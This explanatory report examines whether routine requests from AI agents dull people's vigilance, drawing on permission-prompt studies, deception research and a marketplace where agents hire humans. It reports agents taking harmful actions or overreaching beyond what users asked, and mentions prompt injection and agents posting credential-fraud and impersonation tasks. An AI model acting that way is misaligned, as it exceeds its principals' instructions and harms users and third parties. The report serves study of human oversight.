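# Routine delegation to AI agents and people's ability to notice suspicious requests

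## What is the worry about routine requests from AI agents?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can take actions such as sending messages, running commands or making payments. They often make requests of people, for example by asking a user to approve an action, emailing a colleague for a document or posting a job for somebody to do. Nearly all of these requests are genuine. The worry is that people who deal with them all day will come to treat unusual requests as normal and so become worse at noticing the occasional one from a fraudster or an agent that has gone wrong.

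An accounts clerk might handle forty requests a day from colleagues' AI agents. One is to move an invoice to a different cost centre. Another is to send a deposit before noon, with no reason given. A third repeats, word for word, a request the clerk dealt with yesterday. All forty are genuine, and the clerk has learned that querying them mostly wastes time. A forty-first request, to change a supplier's bank details, looks much the same. It is fraudulent, but the clerk approves it, and the supplier's next payment goes to a thief. The worry is that the clerk might have caught it a year earlier, before the agents arrived.

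### Agents, principals and requests

The description of an agent above is close to the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which treats agents as software systems, built around one or more AI models, that take actions within some environment. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from the law of agency, in which a human agent consents to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). The analogy is loose because software does not consent, but the term identifies who wants the thing done, which is what the recipient of a request most needs to know.

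An *agent-mediated request* is a request that reaches a person through an AI agent, whether their own or someone else's. It may pass through several agents on the way, since one agent can be the user of another.

People cannot always tell when a request came through an AI agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes agents as account-level proxies that read, fill in forms and draft messages inside the user's own account, so what they send can look exactly like what the user sends. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* that the "coworker" agents Google announced in October 2026 instead have their own identities and email addresses on a separate "agents" domain. The clerk's forty requests could have come from either kind of agent, or from both.

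### Three situations

People meet such requests in three rather different situations, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

One kind of routine request comes from a person's own agent, which asks them to approve its actions. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can stop before it runs a command and show a *permission prompt*, a message asking the user to approve that one action. The user is the principal here and knows what they asked for, which should help them judge the request. But the agent may have misunderstood them, or it may have read a web page or file where an attacker planted instructions. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how susceptible people are to deception through their own agents, identifies the critical failure as the harmful action a trusted agent then carries out, more than anything the user comes to believe.

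The clerk's situation is different because it involves answering other people's agents. Microsoft sells an agent that emails suppliers to remind them to confirm an order or to ask why a delivery is late. It can send these messages immediately or save them as drafts for a person to review. *Agentic Email* (2026) relays reports of private individuals who let an agent read their whole inbox, arrange their meetings and answer some messages without asking. The recipient of such a message cannot see what the principal told the agent to do.

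Some people do paid tasks that agents post. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly open on one day in February 2026 on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents to hire people. Ninety-nine of the tasks came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so AI agents did not necessarily write them. Workers could not tell, because the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all ninety-nine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that hiring people this way makes it less clear who is responsible for what gets done.

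A person approving their own agent's action can check it against what they remember wanting, and the clerk can phone the colleague. But the worker on the marketplace may have nobody to phone and no past dealings with the poster to compare the request with.

### The argument in four links

The worry joins four claims:

1. Agents multiply the genuine requests that people receive, and some of these are odd.
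2. People scrutinise such requests less as time goes on.
3. The reduced scrutiny spreads to other requests, including false ones.
4. Attackers profit.

No known study has tested all four links together, so the arguments for and against the worry have to rely on evidence about individual links. The links need quite different kinds of evidence.

Testing the claim about numbers would require counting how many requests people in a given job received before their colleagues had agents, how many they receive now, and what share an experienced colleague would find strange. The available evidence is mostly examples and vendors' figures. Microsoft says that its procurement agent now automates half of the purchase-order email traffic at Farmlands Cooperative, a New Zealand rural supplier. Examples of odd but genuine behaviour are easy to find. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*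 (Heaton, 2026) retells the story of Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, whose personal finance agent posted a report on his private bank accounts in his company's Slack. No attacker was involved; Mac had told the agent to report to a group chat of his agents, and the company had a channel with a similar name. On RentAHuman, one agent account gave "I need a body" as its reason for offering $90 for the design of a robot shell.

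Agents could also reduce the number of requests that people see, and the claim would then be false for those people. The Farmlands agent reads suppliers' emails and gives staff a summary of the changes to approve. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, so an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. If agents send their requests mainly to other software, few people will have the long exposure that the rest of the argument assumes.

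Approval rates are weak evidence that people's scrutiny falls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company, which was arguing for replacing the prompts, takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, a condition its engineers call "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, so they still scrutinize some of what they are asked to approve. A better test is to plant harmful requests among genuine ones and see whether people stop fewer of them after longer exposure. People did stop fewer in Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers. There would be good reason to doubt the claim if people kept catching harmful requests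 at the same rate over weeks of use, or if they dropped only those checks that had never been worth making, since that would be sensible learning.

The closest published statement of the worry is in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of agents wears down the judgement needed to supervise them. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to catch up. These points make adaptation look harder but don't show that it will fail. The signs of decline cited in the reply come from self-reports and recordings of brain activity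 during the use of language models, which are only indirect evidence about a clerk reading payment requests. The argument is also limited to people who supervise agents, and it leaves open whether they become easier for anyone else to fool.

The clerk's case depends on the third claim, that handling genuine agent requests makes people less likely to scrutinize false ones. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some staff to several weeks of genuine agent requests and others to none, then sending everyone the same false requests. It would need two kinds of false request. One would imitate an agent, as the clerk's forty-first request did, and so resemble what the exposed staff are used to. The other, a phone call from a supposed director, would resemble it much less. If scrutiny fell for the first but not the second, the worry would survive in a narrower form, and a firm could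 address it by guarding the channels that agents use. If the exposed staff did no worse on either, or did better because they had learned what genuine requests look like, the claim would be false.

A rise in total fraud losses would be weak evidence that attackers are exploiting reduced attention. Business email compromise (BEC), in which a fraudster poses as a trusted person or supplier, or takes over their account, to redirect a payment or obtain data, was already costing firms a great deal before they had agents, and losses can grow simply because fraudsters make more attempts. A better test would compare the share of attempts that succeed at firms with heavy agent traffic and at similar firms without it. Finding no difference would count against the claim, as would finding that ordinary payment controls, such as calling the supplier on a known number, stop the fraud however little attention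 the clerk pays. Attackers might benefit even if attention never declined, because a false request is easier to pass off when genuine ones look just as strange.

### What "people catch fewer" can mean

Several of these tests depend on whether people catch fewer harmful requests than before. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for decisions under uncertainty, separates the different reasons this could happen.

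Suppose the clerk receives 100 requests, 10 of them harmful. That share is far higher than a real office would see, but it lets us use whole numbers. A harmful request that the clerk stops is a *hit*, and one that gets through is a *miss*. A harmless request that the clerk stops or queries is a *false alarm*. A harmless request that the clerk lets through is a *correct rejection*, because the clerk has rejected the idea that something is wrong.

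*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the framework by placing every case on a single scale of evidence. Harmful requests tend to lie higher on the scale than harmless ones, but the groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups and measures how well someone can tell them apart. The *criterion* is the point on the scale above which the person calls a request harmful. Under the usual assumptions, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A clerk who stops 8 of the 10 harmful requests and queries 9 of the 90 harmless ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1.

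Now let the clerk's catches fall from eight to five. The invented figures below give three ways in which it could happen.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 2.1 |
| Lost ability | 5 | 5 | 27 | 63 | 0.5 |
| Changed threshold | 5 | 5 | 2 | 88 | 2.0 |
| Inattention | 5 | 5 | 6 | 84 | 1.5 |

A clerk who has lost ability confuses harmful requests with harmless ones, and so queries many more harmless requests while missing harmful ones. A clerk whose threshold has changed tells them apart about as well as before but wants more evidence before querying one, which may be reasonable if harmful requests are very rare and queries are burdensome. An inattentive clerk reads roughly five requests in eight as carefully as before and approves the rest unread, so hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion. The d′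 across all requests drops to 1.5, which looks like a partial loss of ability, although the clerk judges the requests that do get read just as before.

These problems need different remedies. Someone who can no longer tell suspicious requests from ordinary ones needs better information, such as the old and new account numbers side by side, or training in what to look for. Someone whose threshold for querying a request has risen needs a reason to lower it, such as a manager who welcomes queries or a realistic idea of what one miss would cost. A lower threshold will bring more false alarms, which the firm must be willing to tolerate. Neither remedy does much for a clerk who is not reading the requests. That clerk needs fewer requests, breaks, or a rule that holds any change of bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier.

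Researchers need to count false alarms as well as hits to tell the explanations apart, and even this can fail. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when people already raise hardly any false alarms, the number cannot fall much further, so a higher threshold looks the same as lost sensitivity. This problem is probably severe in office work, since most clerks query very little.

Psychologists have described four processes that could produce the decline. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in people's detection of rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) treats its cause as still unexplained after more than 75 years of study. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless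 of the task's length. *Habituation* is a weaker response to something after it has been repeated. It can generalise to similar things, so someone who has seen forty routine requests might react less to a suspicious forty-first that resembles them.

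## Which warning signs of fraud do genuine agent requests share?

The clerk who approved the forty-first request may never have wondered whether it was honest. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, communication researcher Timothy Levine's account of why people fall for lies, describes this as normal. People believe what others tell them, and doubt doesn't occur to them until something triggers it. Levine thinks this is mostly good, since most people are honest most of the time. But it also means that people believe liars who do nothing to trigger doubt.

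*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) defines a *trigger* as any stimulus that prompts suspicion, or that turns suspicion into a judgement of deceit. Knowing who sent a message is often not enough to trigger suspicion. The paper cites research in which people did not start to question a message merely because it came from a well-known politician. The label "AI agent" may therefore not put recipients on their guard.

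People sorted truths from lies with an average accuracy of 54% across hundreds of laboratory studies, where guessing would give 50% (Levine, *When to believe lies*). Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people do even worse in ordinary life, because in a study the researcher's question prompts them to consider whether somebody is lying. He gives the example of research assistants who pose as participants. Real participants hardly ever suspect them, so their accuracy is close to zero. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, also reports that people seldom judge honesty unprompted.

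Making people suspicious of everything doesn't help much. Levine reports that suspicion improves accuracy on lies and worsens it on truths, and that the gains and losses average out. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion with little change in sensitivity. He finds more promise in the content of a message, which listeners can compare with what they already know. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) treats plausibility as how typical or probable a statement is in its context.

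If an oddity arouses suspicion because it is unusual, it will stop doing so once agents make it common, although Levine does not draw this conclusion. A request from an unfamiliar address stands out when such requests are one in a hundred, but not when they are thirty in a hundred.

A clerk would be partly right to stop reacting to a warning sign that many genuine agent requests share. Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that 60% of fraudulent requests but only 2% of genuine ones are urgent. Among 100,000 requests, 60 fraudulent and 1,998 genuine ones would be urgent, so a clerk who queried every urgent request would make about 34 queries for each fraud caught. If agents raised the urgent share of genuine requests to 20%, there would be 19,980 urgent genuine requests, and the clerk would make about 334 queries for each fraud caught. The clerk's d′,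 a measure of how well they tell fraudulent requests from genuine ones, would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. Agents could therefore make fraud harder to spot even if clerks were as attentive as before and followed the same rule.

### An objection to the theory

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, denies that people believe by default. Instead, people use whatever evidence bears on the particular statement, and when that evidence is weak they rely on what they know about the situation. They usually guess "true" because people usually tell the truth. Where they expect lies, as police officers often do, they lean towards disbelief, and some experiments find that they do so just as quickly. Street also objects that truth-default theory's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that makes a person suspicious counts as a trigger, it is hard to see what finding could contradict the theory.

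Levine maintains that researchers have tested and replicated all of the theory's major claims, and that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. His criticism of laboratory tasks, made against a different study, could also apply to Street's evidence, since many of the experiments ask people outright to judge honesty. These points don't fully answer the complaint about triggers. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance which features of a request should arouse suspicion. The two have since compared their accounts in a joint paper, *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024).

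Street's and Levine's theories both predict that a warning sign loses its force when genuine agent requests share it. On Street's account, such a sign gives the clerk little information about a particular request, so the clerk relies on the general rule that agents' requests are nearly always fine. The theories differ more over the remedy. If Street is right, credible news that fraud had become common could lead the clerk to disbelieve requests. Levine's experiments suggest that a warning would weaken the clerk's readiness to believe but not remove it.

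### Checking the signs one by one

In fraud training, staff commonly learn to watch for unfamiliar addresses, go-betweens, contact at odd hours, urgency, secrecy, requests for codes or access, changed bank details, and departures from procedure. The table compares each sign with what genuine agents do.

| Warning sign | Genuine agent behaviour | Likely effect on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar address | Google's "coworker" agents write from their own addresses on a separate domain | Weaker, at least until staff know the domain |
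| Go-between | Every agent-mediated request has one | Lost |
| Odd hours | Software can send messages at any hour | Probably weaker |
| Urgency | Microsoft's purchasing agent chases late deliveries | Somewhat weaker |
| Codes or access | A user's own agent may need the user to sign in somewhere | Weaker for one's own agent only |
| Departure from procedure | Shane Mac's finance agent posted a private bank report in the company's Slack | Somewhat weaker |
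| Secrecy | A routine task seldom gives an agent reason to ask for it | Intact |
| Changed bank details | Suppliers do not change banks more often because agents send the emails | Intact |

Most of these entries rest on what agents can do or on a single case. How far a sign has weakened depends on the share of genuine requests that show it, which can't be estimated from an anecdote about Slack. The entry for odd hours has the least support, because an agent that can write at three in the morning may still do nearly all its work while its user is awake. When agents act inside the user's own account, familiar addresses become less reassuring, though unfamiliar ones don't become more common. A verifiable identity for each agent would help people judge requests from both kinds of address.

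The warning signs that become less useful mostly concern how a request arrives, while the two that remain useful concern what the sender wants the recipient to do or conceal. Levine makes a similar distinction when he advises interviewers to ignore behavioural cues and the general impression a speaker gives, and to ask whether the content makes sense given everything else they know. On that view, the clerk might lose little if an unfamiliar address stops being a warning sign, since it was never good evidence of fraud.

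I doubt the loss is so harmless on Levine's own premises, because someone who has no suspicion does not examine the content. An unfamiliar address may be poor evidence and still be useful if it makes the clerk stop and read the account number. Without it, the clerk has to notice unprompted that the account number differs from the one on file, which is easy to miss in a long summary of changes.

Another weakness of secrecy as a warning sign is that a fraudster doesn't have to ask for it. Someone who wants to divert a supplier's payment does have to give a new account, so changed bank details look like the most dependable sign in the table. They are also the easiest for a firm to check by phone.

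### Assistants that speak for a manager

How quickly the other warning signs become less useful depends on how many agent-mediated messages people receive. Microsoft's agent handles half of the purchase-order email at Farmlands, but that is one task at one company. Broader statistics tend to measure something else. For example, *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, July 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of American adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, but that includes any use of a chatbot, such as asking for a recipe. The paper also mentions assistants at Accenture that deal with employees' leave requests, but gives no count of the messages.

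Its own experiments are more useful because they suggest which messages managers would hand over. In the most realistic one, 599 people with supervisory jobs believed they were leading an online team. They had to collect feedback on six topics, and for each they chose whether to call their team members themselves or have an automated assistant do it. They chose the assistant for 71% of operational topics, such as deadlines and work allocation, but for only 31% of sensitive ones, such as bullying. The team did not exist, so their choices had no consequences.

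If managers behave this way at work, staff will get used to hearing from an assistant about schedules and tasks, but will still find it odd when an assistant asks about harassment. A request to pay an invoice is more like the routine messages. A fraudster posing as a manager's assistant could therefore ask for money without seeming odd, if staff's ease with genuine messages carries over to fraudulent ones. The experiment did not include any topic involving payments.

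Managers are still somewhat reluctant to delegate to AI. In another experiment, 302 managers considered routine team communications such as schedule updates. Those offered an AI assistant said they would use it 41% of the time on average, compared with 49% for those offered a human assistant. They also expected the AI to convey less care for their staff. In a third experiment, Raveendhran and colleagues showed people an email that an AI had written to an overworked employee. Those who saw a warm version said they would delegate 32% of their communication, compared with 22% for those who saw a distant version. People might therefore delegate more if the AI's messages were better written.

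These results give some reason to think that recipients will trust an assistant's message less than one from the manager, which would weaken the worry. If people distrust agents, a message from a go-between could itself raise suspicion and so remain a warning sign. But this evidence is indirect, because Raveendhran and colleagues measured what managers expected and did not study how subordinates respond. An employee can find a message cold without doubting that it is genuine. The paper also cites earlier work in which people disclosed more when they dealt with technology, which would help an attacker seeking information.

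In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) is less hopeful about distrust. The essay opens with students who used references that an AI had made up. Levine extends truth-default theory to AI and argues that people do not consider whether information is true unless something prompts them to. The essay is about misinformation, so it offers at most a prediction about requests. Even if recipients began by distrusting agents, they would have to stay distrustful through months of genuine requests, and they would query many of them.

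### Harmless and abusive tasks on RentAHuman

Harmless and abusive requests appear side by side on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people, so the two can be compared. In Mehta and Deshkumar's study, two coders independently marked all 303 tasks as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. When discussion could not settle a disagreement about relevance, they treated the task as harmless, so the counts of abusive tasks should err on the low side.

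The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first round. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, and 0.86 is high. But the paper also counts 24 disagreements, which would put kappa at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, because two coders will agree on most tasks by chance when most tasks are harmless. The labels are probably less reliable than the paper suggests.

The largest class was reconnaissance, with 12 tasks. Eight involved credential fraud, such as opening email accounts in bulk. Five were meant to manipulate social media and another five to exploit referral bonuses. Four were requests for somebody to assume another person's professional identity, and one was a request for help with one-time login codes. These add up to 35, but the paper reports 51 abusive tasks in its test of screening rules. Depending on which number is right, between 12% and 17% of the tasks were abusive.

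Some of these requests would worry anyone. One poster offered $60 an hour to a person who would sit job interviews under someone else's profile and then attend the daily team meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". The reconnaissance tasks are much harder to judge. One was to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours. Another paid $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data left in. A third was to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, holding a cold soft drink.

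The coders marked these twelve requests as relevant to security because the same method could be used to scout a target, but the paper reports no harm from them. Seven came from a single automated system that collected the results of phone calls, and it may have just been a business checking its listings. Strangeness was a poor guide to abuse here, since the request for a robot shell, one of the oddest on the site, fits none of the six classes. Even a worker who read the opening-hours task carefully could not have known what the answer was for.

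A task's demands were more informative. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to flag features such as account creation, login codes, contact outside the platform and language about confidentiality or impersonation. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which the coders had judged abusive. The rule for confidentiality and impersonation flagged only two tasks, both abusive, which is slight evidence that secrecy still distinguishes fraud from genuine agent requests. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tested them on the same tasks. The rules would almost certainly do worse on new ones, especially if posters learned to avoid the wording that triggers them.

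In the study, one request for new email accounts drew 87 applications and the request about login codes drew 79, while the median task drew 29. These counts don't show that applicants had stopped noticing anything wrong, since they may have noticed and wanted the money anyway. The study also can't show what workers accepted, because applying for a task is not the same as accepting it. The total number of applications is uncertain too, since the paper's text gives 50,953 and its table gives 29,953.

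The site's records of finished work are little better. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 were listed with no places filled. Some people may still have done the work, because a requester could ask applicants for proof and then never hire them. One researcher followed an Instagram page for such a task, sent a screenshot and heard nothing more. In any case, the marketplace had opened only that month, so its workers had had little time to get used to agents' requests.

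## Do people still read what an agent asks them to approve?

Workers on RentAHuman had had a few weeks at most to get used to agents' requests. Programmers who use coding agents have had much longer, and Anthropic estimates that they face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. The second link in the argument is that people scrutinise requests less over time. If that is true, programmers should be among the first to do so.

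### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement describes the largest test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

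Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic was about to make an automated reviewer the default in place of the prompts. That reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that testers stopped.

This is a poor result for human review, though perhaps not quite as poor as 13.6% sounds. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them more willing to approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% counts only refusals, so some of the other 910 testers may have noticed the danger but approved the command because it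 would run on a test machine. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful that ordinary users don't have.

It is also unclear how many testers could have recognised the danger. The announcement calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption in Anthropic's article calls them "paid developers". Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was promoting the automated reviewer, and it describes the method in only a few sentences. In its March 2026 account of the reviewer, Anthropic concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

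Some evidence from real projects is consistent with the test. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. People evidently do let harmful actions through in their own work. The figure can't show how often this happens, because it covers only flagged sessions. Some of the harmful actions may never have produced an approval prompt, since users can exempt whole classes of command.

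### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. At first sight, this fits the worry that routine delegation makes people less able to notice suspicious requests.

However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. The comparison would still be fair if the timing of the command had been randomised. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through" the session, and does not mention randomising when it happened.

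The swap's position matters because a tester who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts than one who reads them. If the swap came 30 minutes into every session, a careless tester might have answered 60 prompts by then and a careful one 20. The testers who saw the swap after many prompts would be mostly careless ones, and they would stop fewer commands even if nobody's attention had faded.

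Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the two groups, but if they included everybody, about 15 of the roughly 300 testers in the late group stopped the command. A gap this wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance even if the late group had only about 100 testers.

If scrutiny did decline, the figures don't show how. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate d′, the measure of how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If early testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate for Claude Code's users in general, their d′ would be 0.9. If late testers also refused 3%, their d′ would be only 0.2, and they would have lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. If late testers refused 0.5%, their d′ would still be 0.9, and they would only have wanted more evidence before refusing. A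 rate of 0.9% would be consistent with testers judging as well as before but reading fewer of the prompts. Many testers answered dozens of harmless prompts, so the session records could probably show which of these happened. Experiments on long monitoring tasks, in which each person meets many signals, can better show whether attention fades.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's usual evidence for approval fatigue is the approval rate, which it put at 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August.

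Careful and careless users can have the same high approval rate. If 5 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a user who reads them all might stop those 5 and also refuse 25 harmless ones out of caution. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random would most likely stop none of the harmful ones, yet both users would approve 97%. Even the automated reviewer at Cursor, which makes a programming editor with a built-in agent, approves about 96% of the actions it checks, although it never gets tired. It checks only actions that need judgement, because fixed rules and isolation deal with the rest.

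The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Between March and August, users may have grown more careless, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The group of users answering prompts also changed, since some switched to automated review.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A user may reject a plan just to have something built differently, while a prompt to run one command leaves much less to disagree about. The difference therefore doesn't show that users would refuse more prompts if they read them.

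Many users have turned off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

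These figures are better evidence of reduced scrutiny than the approval rate, since nobody can scrutinise a request they never see. They are weaker evidence that people have become worse at noticing suspicious requests, because someone who turns off the prompts on a machine that holds nothing valuable may have made a sensible choice.

Experienced users seem to shift their attention as well as reduce it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites usage data showing that newcomers let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent on about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something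 goes wrong. That may be an efficient way to supervise a programming task, but it wouldn't help with an action that does its damage immediately, such as a payment.

### What users say about it

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the agent kept "asking for similar permissions" and "after that, I stopped caring".

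Others gave different reasons. One often approved requests without much thought to finish something on time. Another, who sometimes bypassed the prompts, complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the pressure to keep moving, and that software should not treat it as a sign of what the user wants. The reason matters when judging whether delegation erodes people's vigilance. A programmer who skips the prompts before a deadline may read them again the following week, whereas one who has stopped caring about familiar requests may not.

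In the survey, 63.6% of respondents also said they check a request more closely when it is unexpected, and 76.6% said they do so when it would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. Routine approval might do little harm if people do behave this way, because they would save their attention for the requests that need it. But someone who skims has to notice that a request is unexpected before they can check it more closely. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared during ordinary coding work, even though it ought to have seemed unexpected.

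People may also overstate how careful they are. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, only 3 said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" just to make a prompt go away. The sample is too small to weigh against the larger survey, but the difference between the two results suggests how much the answer depends on whom researchers ask.

### When reading the prompt is not enough

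An attentive user can still approve something harmful if the prompt doesn't show what is wrong with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, a short command that runs a script looks the same whatever the script contains.

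Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an unremarkable name. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains the full invoice records.

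Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They took a median of 16 seconds over each decision, so most of them were probably not clicking by reflex. The fullest prompt repeated the user's original instruction and connected it to what the agent had done so far, and volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. They were more cautious, approving slightly fewer of the safe requests too, but they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Their d′, which measures that ability, works out at about 1.8, against 1.3 with the conventional prompt. However, they took about twice as long over each decision, which would be demanding for someone with a hundred prompts to answer.

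Most of the gain came from giving people more information. A plain chronological list with the same facts as the fullest version reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

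| Test | Harmful requests | Share stopped | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

The people in Yan's study were clearly reading the requests. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some of the actions counted as overreach were fairly harmless, so approving them was not always a mistake.

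The 13.6% is therefore not a fixed measure of how well people review agents. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of everyday actions, and their session took about 11 minutes. Harmful requests were also far more common than in Anthropic's test, which probably made participants more likely to suspect the next one. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test than to Yan's in session length and in how rare harmful requests are, but what users stand to lose at work differs from both tests.

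One of Yan's findings counts against blaming careless approvals on the number of prompts alone. Another group of participants set rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money. They could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time, and mostly chose to have it ask. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for participants who decided on every action, but approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40.3% for the other group. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw, and because all the late recruits went into this group.

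### Hidden defects and confident users

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined a later stage, when the agent has finished and the user decides whether to accept its work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a visible fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a hidden defect that the checks missed. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

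In one task, for instance, the agent had to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at four or five out of five. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking users how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the errors.

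Most participants who missed defects had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't realise what it meant. Those who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed one, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

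These participants looked at and tested the work, but many didn't work out what might be wrong with it, which is a different failure from approving a prompt unread. A clerk could make the same mistake with a payment request by checking that the invoice total is correct but not comparing the account number with the one on file.

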